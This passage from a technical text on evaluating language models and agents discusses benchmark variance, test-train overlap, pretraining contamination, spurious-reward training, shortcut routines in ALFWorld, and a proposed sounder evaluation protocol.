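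The first term comes from the choice of questions, and more seeds don't reduce it. Suppose a model has an 80% chance on a third of all possible questions and a 5% chance on the rest, for a true accuracy of 30%. On a 30-question test, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 8.4 points with one seed, 6.7 with ten, and 6.5 with an unlimited number. Comparing two models on the same questions cancels some of this uncertainty, but it remains when predicting how either will do on next year's questions.

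Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under uniform conditions. The table gives some of their percentage scores, averaged over ten seeds, first for the starting model and then for the version trained further. The first four trained versions come from reinforcement learning, and OpenThinker comes from supervised learning on worked solutions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
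| LIMR, 7B | 20.7 / 30.7 | 8.7 / 7.8 |
| Oat-Zero, 7B | 20.7 / 28.0 | 8.7 / 8.8 |
| FastCuRL, 1.5B | 28.7 / 36.3 | 22.3 / 27.0 |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 28.7 / 37.0 | 22.3 / 30.3 |
| OpenThinker, 7B | 12.3 / 30.5 | 7.3 / 26.0 |

LIMR and Oat-Zero gained 7 to 10 points on the 2024 questions and nothing on the 2025 ones. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, which repeated selection on a popular benchmark could well cause. But the 2025 questions were also harder for the starting models, so a modest improvement would be enough to solve fewer of them. With only 30 questions a year, the two explanations are hard to separate. DeepScaleR made similar gains in both years, so reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to this pattern.

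### Test questions that repeat training questions

A held-out set can also overlap with the training set. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, examined three popular sets of factual questions, all split at random into training and test questions. There were no exact duplicates, but annotators who checked 1,000 test questions from each set found that between 27.5% and 33.6% had a paraphrase with the same answer in the training set. Most of the paraphrases differed by only a word or two. In one pair, both questions asked for the actor who played Pink in *The Wall*, but only one named the band. Between 58% and 72% of the test answers also appeared somewhere in the training set.

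The table gives exact-match scores on one of the sets, Natural Questions. FiD retrieves 100 passages before it answers, while T5 and BART answer from what their networks stored during training. The nearest-neighbour program finds the most similar training question and repeats its answer.

| Model | All questions | Repeated question | Only the answer repeats | Neither repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
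| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5, 11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

BART's score of 26.5% does not alone show that it can answer new questions, because the nearest-neighbour program does as well and can only return answers it has stored. Repeated questions make up 32.5% of the test set, and BART gets 67.6% of them right, so they account for about 22 of its 26.5 points. They account for about 23 of FiD's 51.4 points, so retrieval evidently helps with questions that don't repeat.

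Memorising explains only part of the difference between the columns. Lewis and colleagues point out that common answers, such as countries and famous people, are less likely to appear in the group where neither question nor answer repeats, so that group is probably harder for any model. Still, this overlap makes the generalisation gap look smaller than it is, because memorising raises both the training and test scores. The same could happen to a search agent trained and tested on random halves of one collection.

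### Test questions seen in pretraining

Removing questions that overlap with the reinforcement-learning set is not enough to make a held-out test clean, because the test may have been in the model's pretraining text. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models only the first part of each question. Given the first 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of MATH500 questions and gave the correct answer for 53.6%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which has 100 questions, Qwen completed none and answered 2% correctly.

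A strong mathematician might occasionally guess how a standard problem ends, but not the exact wording of half of them, so Qwen's training data must have included many of these questions. The evidence is weaker for some of the other benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' six-test average. On the same 60% test, Qwen completed 20% of the AIME 2024 questions, none of the AIME 2025 questions and one of the 272 in Minerva Math, a set of university science problems.

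The larger Qwen model scored high on MATH500 with a solved example in its prompt, so it could already produce many of the answers. We can't tell from that score whether it was working them out or remembering them. But recall of test questions is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because accuracy on Minerva Math also rose after training on the sail question alone, from 8.1% to 30.2% at the best checkpoint.

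Wu and colleagues also studied *spurious rewards*, which have no useful connection to the quality of an answer. When a coin flip decided each reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved on MATH500, while Llama did not. Much of the improvement only brought Qwen up to the score it had achieved before training when tested without a chat template, the standard markup for a conversation. Learning to handle the template would produce that part of the improvement without any recall.

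GRPO can make use of random rewards because of how it limits its updates. With a typical setting, the objective corrects a token's probability once it falls below 0.8 times or rises above 1.2 times its old value. For a token with a probability of 50%, the limits are 40% and 60%, and corrections can go either way. For a token at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, which is impossible to reach, so the only corrections are those that raise the probability. Random rewards therefore gradually strengthen whatever the model is already likely to produce, which could equally be a memorised answer or a sound method.

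To test the model on questions it could not have seen, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions, and trained on 700 of them at a time. The exact answers have many decimals, so they used a reward that gives credit for coming close:

$$r = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\min(|a-b|,\,1) - \tfrac{1}{2}\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the correct one and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With this reward, Qwen improved steadily and ended up scoring higher than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable improvements on five-step expressions and less improvement on ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones quickly ruined its performance.

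Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the gains from spurious rewards on MATH500. Their results support this, but MATH500 and their long-arithmetic test differ in more than contamination. Long arithmetic requires precise calculation, while a MATH500 problem may need only a familiar method and a properly finished answer. New competition-style problems of matching difficulty would give a closer comparison.

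Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the network. They measured *perplexity*, which is low when a model finds a text predictable:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_T\right)^{-1/T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $p_t$ is the probability the model gives token $t$ after reading everything before it. During training with incorrect rewards, the correct answers to MATH500 questions became more predictable to Qwen, while the full text of the questions and answers became less predictable. In Llama and OLMo, another family of models, both the answers and the full text became less predictable. Yan and colleagues also copied internal signals from the trained Qwen model into the original one, layer by layer, and traced the recovered answers mainly to layers 18 to 20. By strengthening or weakening certain units in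 those layers, they could raise or lower the score on contaminated tests.

These experiments make recall more plausible, but they rest on a loose definition of it. Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but better formatting could also cause that change. They chose Minerva Math as a contaminated benchmark because its scores moved so much, although Wu and colleagues had found almost no memorised questions in it. Scores on LiveMathBench, their clean comparison, also rose slightly. The same questions improved there under correct, incorrect and random rewards, which Yan and colleagues attribute to format and to skills the model already had.

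### Held-out games that a fixed routine can solve

Even when every test item is new, an agent may succeed without the skill the test is supposed to measure. ALFWorld, the collection of household games, uses the same generator as QAit, and its main test has 134 "unseen" games. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) notes that these games come from the same six types of task as the training games, such as cleaning an object and putting it somewhere. The paper's simple baseline, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on example runs, solved 94.1% of them, more than the 89.6% the paper lists for a rule-based expert.

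That makes ALFWorld a fair test of new items from the same distribution, but not of new kinds of task. For a harder test, Ferraz and colleagues trained agents on some task types and held out the others. For example, an agent might learn to clean objects and then be tested on heating them.

A more serious weakness lies in what the agent can see. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) wrote a script that looks for an object, such as a bowl, by checking the kinds of furniture where that object was most often found in the training games. At each stop, the script reads only whether the object is there. Once it has the object, it carries out a fixed series of commands for that type of task. The script solved all 134 unseen games in an average of 9.7 steps.

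Besides a description of the room, many agents receive a list of the commands possible at each step, and "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" is on the list only when the bowl is in that cabinet. A version of the script that read only this list also solved every game. When Chen and Chen added false "take" commands at every stop, this version's success rate fell to 18.7%, while the version that read the descriptions still solved every game.

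They ran similar tests on a 7-billion-parameter agent trained with GiGPO. The table gives its success rate on the unseen games as a percentage.

| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Normal game | 91.8 |
| All descriptions blank | 74.6 |
| False "take" commands in the list | 83.6 |
| Blank descriptions and false commands | 23.9 |
| False hint about where to look | 64.9 |

In most games, the agent could do without either source of information as long as it had the other. It never saw blank descriptions or false commands in training, so confusion may have caused part of each drop. But confusion can only lower the 74.6%, so that result is hard to dismiss.

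The list of commands is only one reason for high scores in ALFWorld. Ferraz and colleagues' agent still reached 94.1% with a fixed set of command patterns instead. Object locations and tasks are regular enough that an agent can complete many games with a learned routine. This routine works on new games, so learning it differs from memorising stored answers in QAit. Xi and colleagues' agent became much better at hard ALFWorld tasks after practising easy ones, but it may have learned this routine and little about how to search less regular houses.

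### A sounder protocol

QAit's ten-house experiment would be easy to repeat without most of these problems. The generator could supply 1,000 development houses and 10,000 test houses in addition to the ten training houses, with one question per house so that the test questions are independent. The researchers would choose each run's checkpoint by its development accuracy and use the test set only once, after all their choices were final.

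They would also train at least five agents, each with a new seed and a new draw of ten houses, and report all of them. Cobbe and colleagues did this with CoinRun's levels. If $R$ runs have average accuracy $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s_R$, a 95% confidence interval for the method's average accuracy is

$$\bar{x} \pm t\,\frac{s_R}{\sqrt{R}}$$

where $t$ depends on the number of runs and is 2.78 for five. Suppose that five agents score 49%, 51%, 52%, 55% and 58% on yes-or-no questions. Their average is 53% and the interval runs from about 48.6% to 57.4%, so the method may be no better than guessing, although its best run looks promising.

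A comparison between two agents is more precise when both answer the same questions. Suppose that on 500 questions, agent A alone is right on 40 and agent B alone is right on 20, so A leads by 4 points. The standard error of that lead depends mainly on the 60 questions where they differ, and is $\sqrt{60 - 20^2/500}\,/\,500$, or about 1.5 points. If the agents had answered separate sets of 500 questions, with accuracies near 50%, the standard error would have been about 3.2 points, and the same lead would have been weak evidence that A is better. These standard errors account only for the choice of questions, not for variation between training runs, so comparing two training methods still takes several runs of each.

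Every score also needs a baseline that uses no evidence. For QAit, this could be the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, together with the trained agent's accuracy when given only the question. ALFWorld needs a scripted routine as well. With a pretrained model, researchers should measure accuracy before training, using a good prompt and the same numerical precision as afterwards.

Finally, the test questions should be newer than the model. A generator can produce them after training ends, while questions that people write must be published after the pretraining data ends. Where neither is possible, Wu and colleagues' partial-question test can expose some leaks, though a model may have memorised an answer without being able to reproduce the question.

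An agent may answer new questions correctly by following a routine like the one that solves ALFWorld. Researchers should therefore also change the evidence, for instance by moving the soda to another room, and check that the agent's answer changes with it.
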